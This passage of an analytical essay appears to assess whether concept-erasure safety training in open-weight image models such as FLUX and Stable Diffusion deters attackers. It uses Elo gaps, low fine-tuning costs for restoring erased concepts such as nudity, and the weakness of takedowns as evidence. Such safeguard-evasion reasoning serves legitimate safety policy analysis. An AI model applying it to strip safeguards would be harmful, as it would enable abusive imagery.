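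The argument weakens when the protected model is much better than the free alternatives. Elo ratings measure this gap by turning people's choices between pairs of pictures into points. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. In the company's internal tests, FLUX 3 Image Klein scored 91 points higher than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B at generating pictures from text and 70 points higher at editing them, so people would prefer the newer model about 63% of the time for generation and 60% for editing. This is a clear improvement, but the older model would still produce the preferred picture in more than a third of comparisons. A lead of 400 points, which means winning 91% of comparisons, would be a much stronger reason to attack the protected model instead of using another.

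Overall ratings may also overstate the gap between models for nude images. A model trained on little nudity can be excellent at products and landscapes but poor at bodies, even after fine-tuning. The unprotected model would then be the better choice for nude images, as older versions of Stable Diffusion probably were in 2022.

The argument is also weaker when the developer never released an unprotected version. Nobody outside Black Forest Labs can download FLUX.2 as it was before safety training, so an attacker has to fine-tune the model on pictures. Fine-tuning cost less than a dollar for objects erased from Stable Diffusion. It could cost more if the developer both filtered the data and suppressed the concept, since less of the concept would remain in the model, but judging by the art-free model, the difference may be small.

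Only one person has to do the work of restoring a removed concept. Once that person shares the resulting model, everyone else can simply download it. Black Forest Labs therefore relies on sharing sites to remove such models and sends takedown requests itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives reason to doubt that this will work, since copies remained on the same site that had hosted the original.

A developer can avoid the problem by not publishing the weights. Black Forest Labs launched a faster and stronger model on 3 December 2026 and offers it through its online service (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). Companies can also license FLUX weights and fine-tune them on their own hardware. They could train the safeguards away as easily as anyone else, but the developer would know who had the files and could enforce a contract. A private user who wants to do the same can use only the open models.
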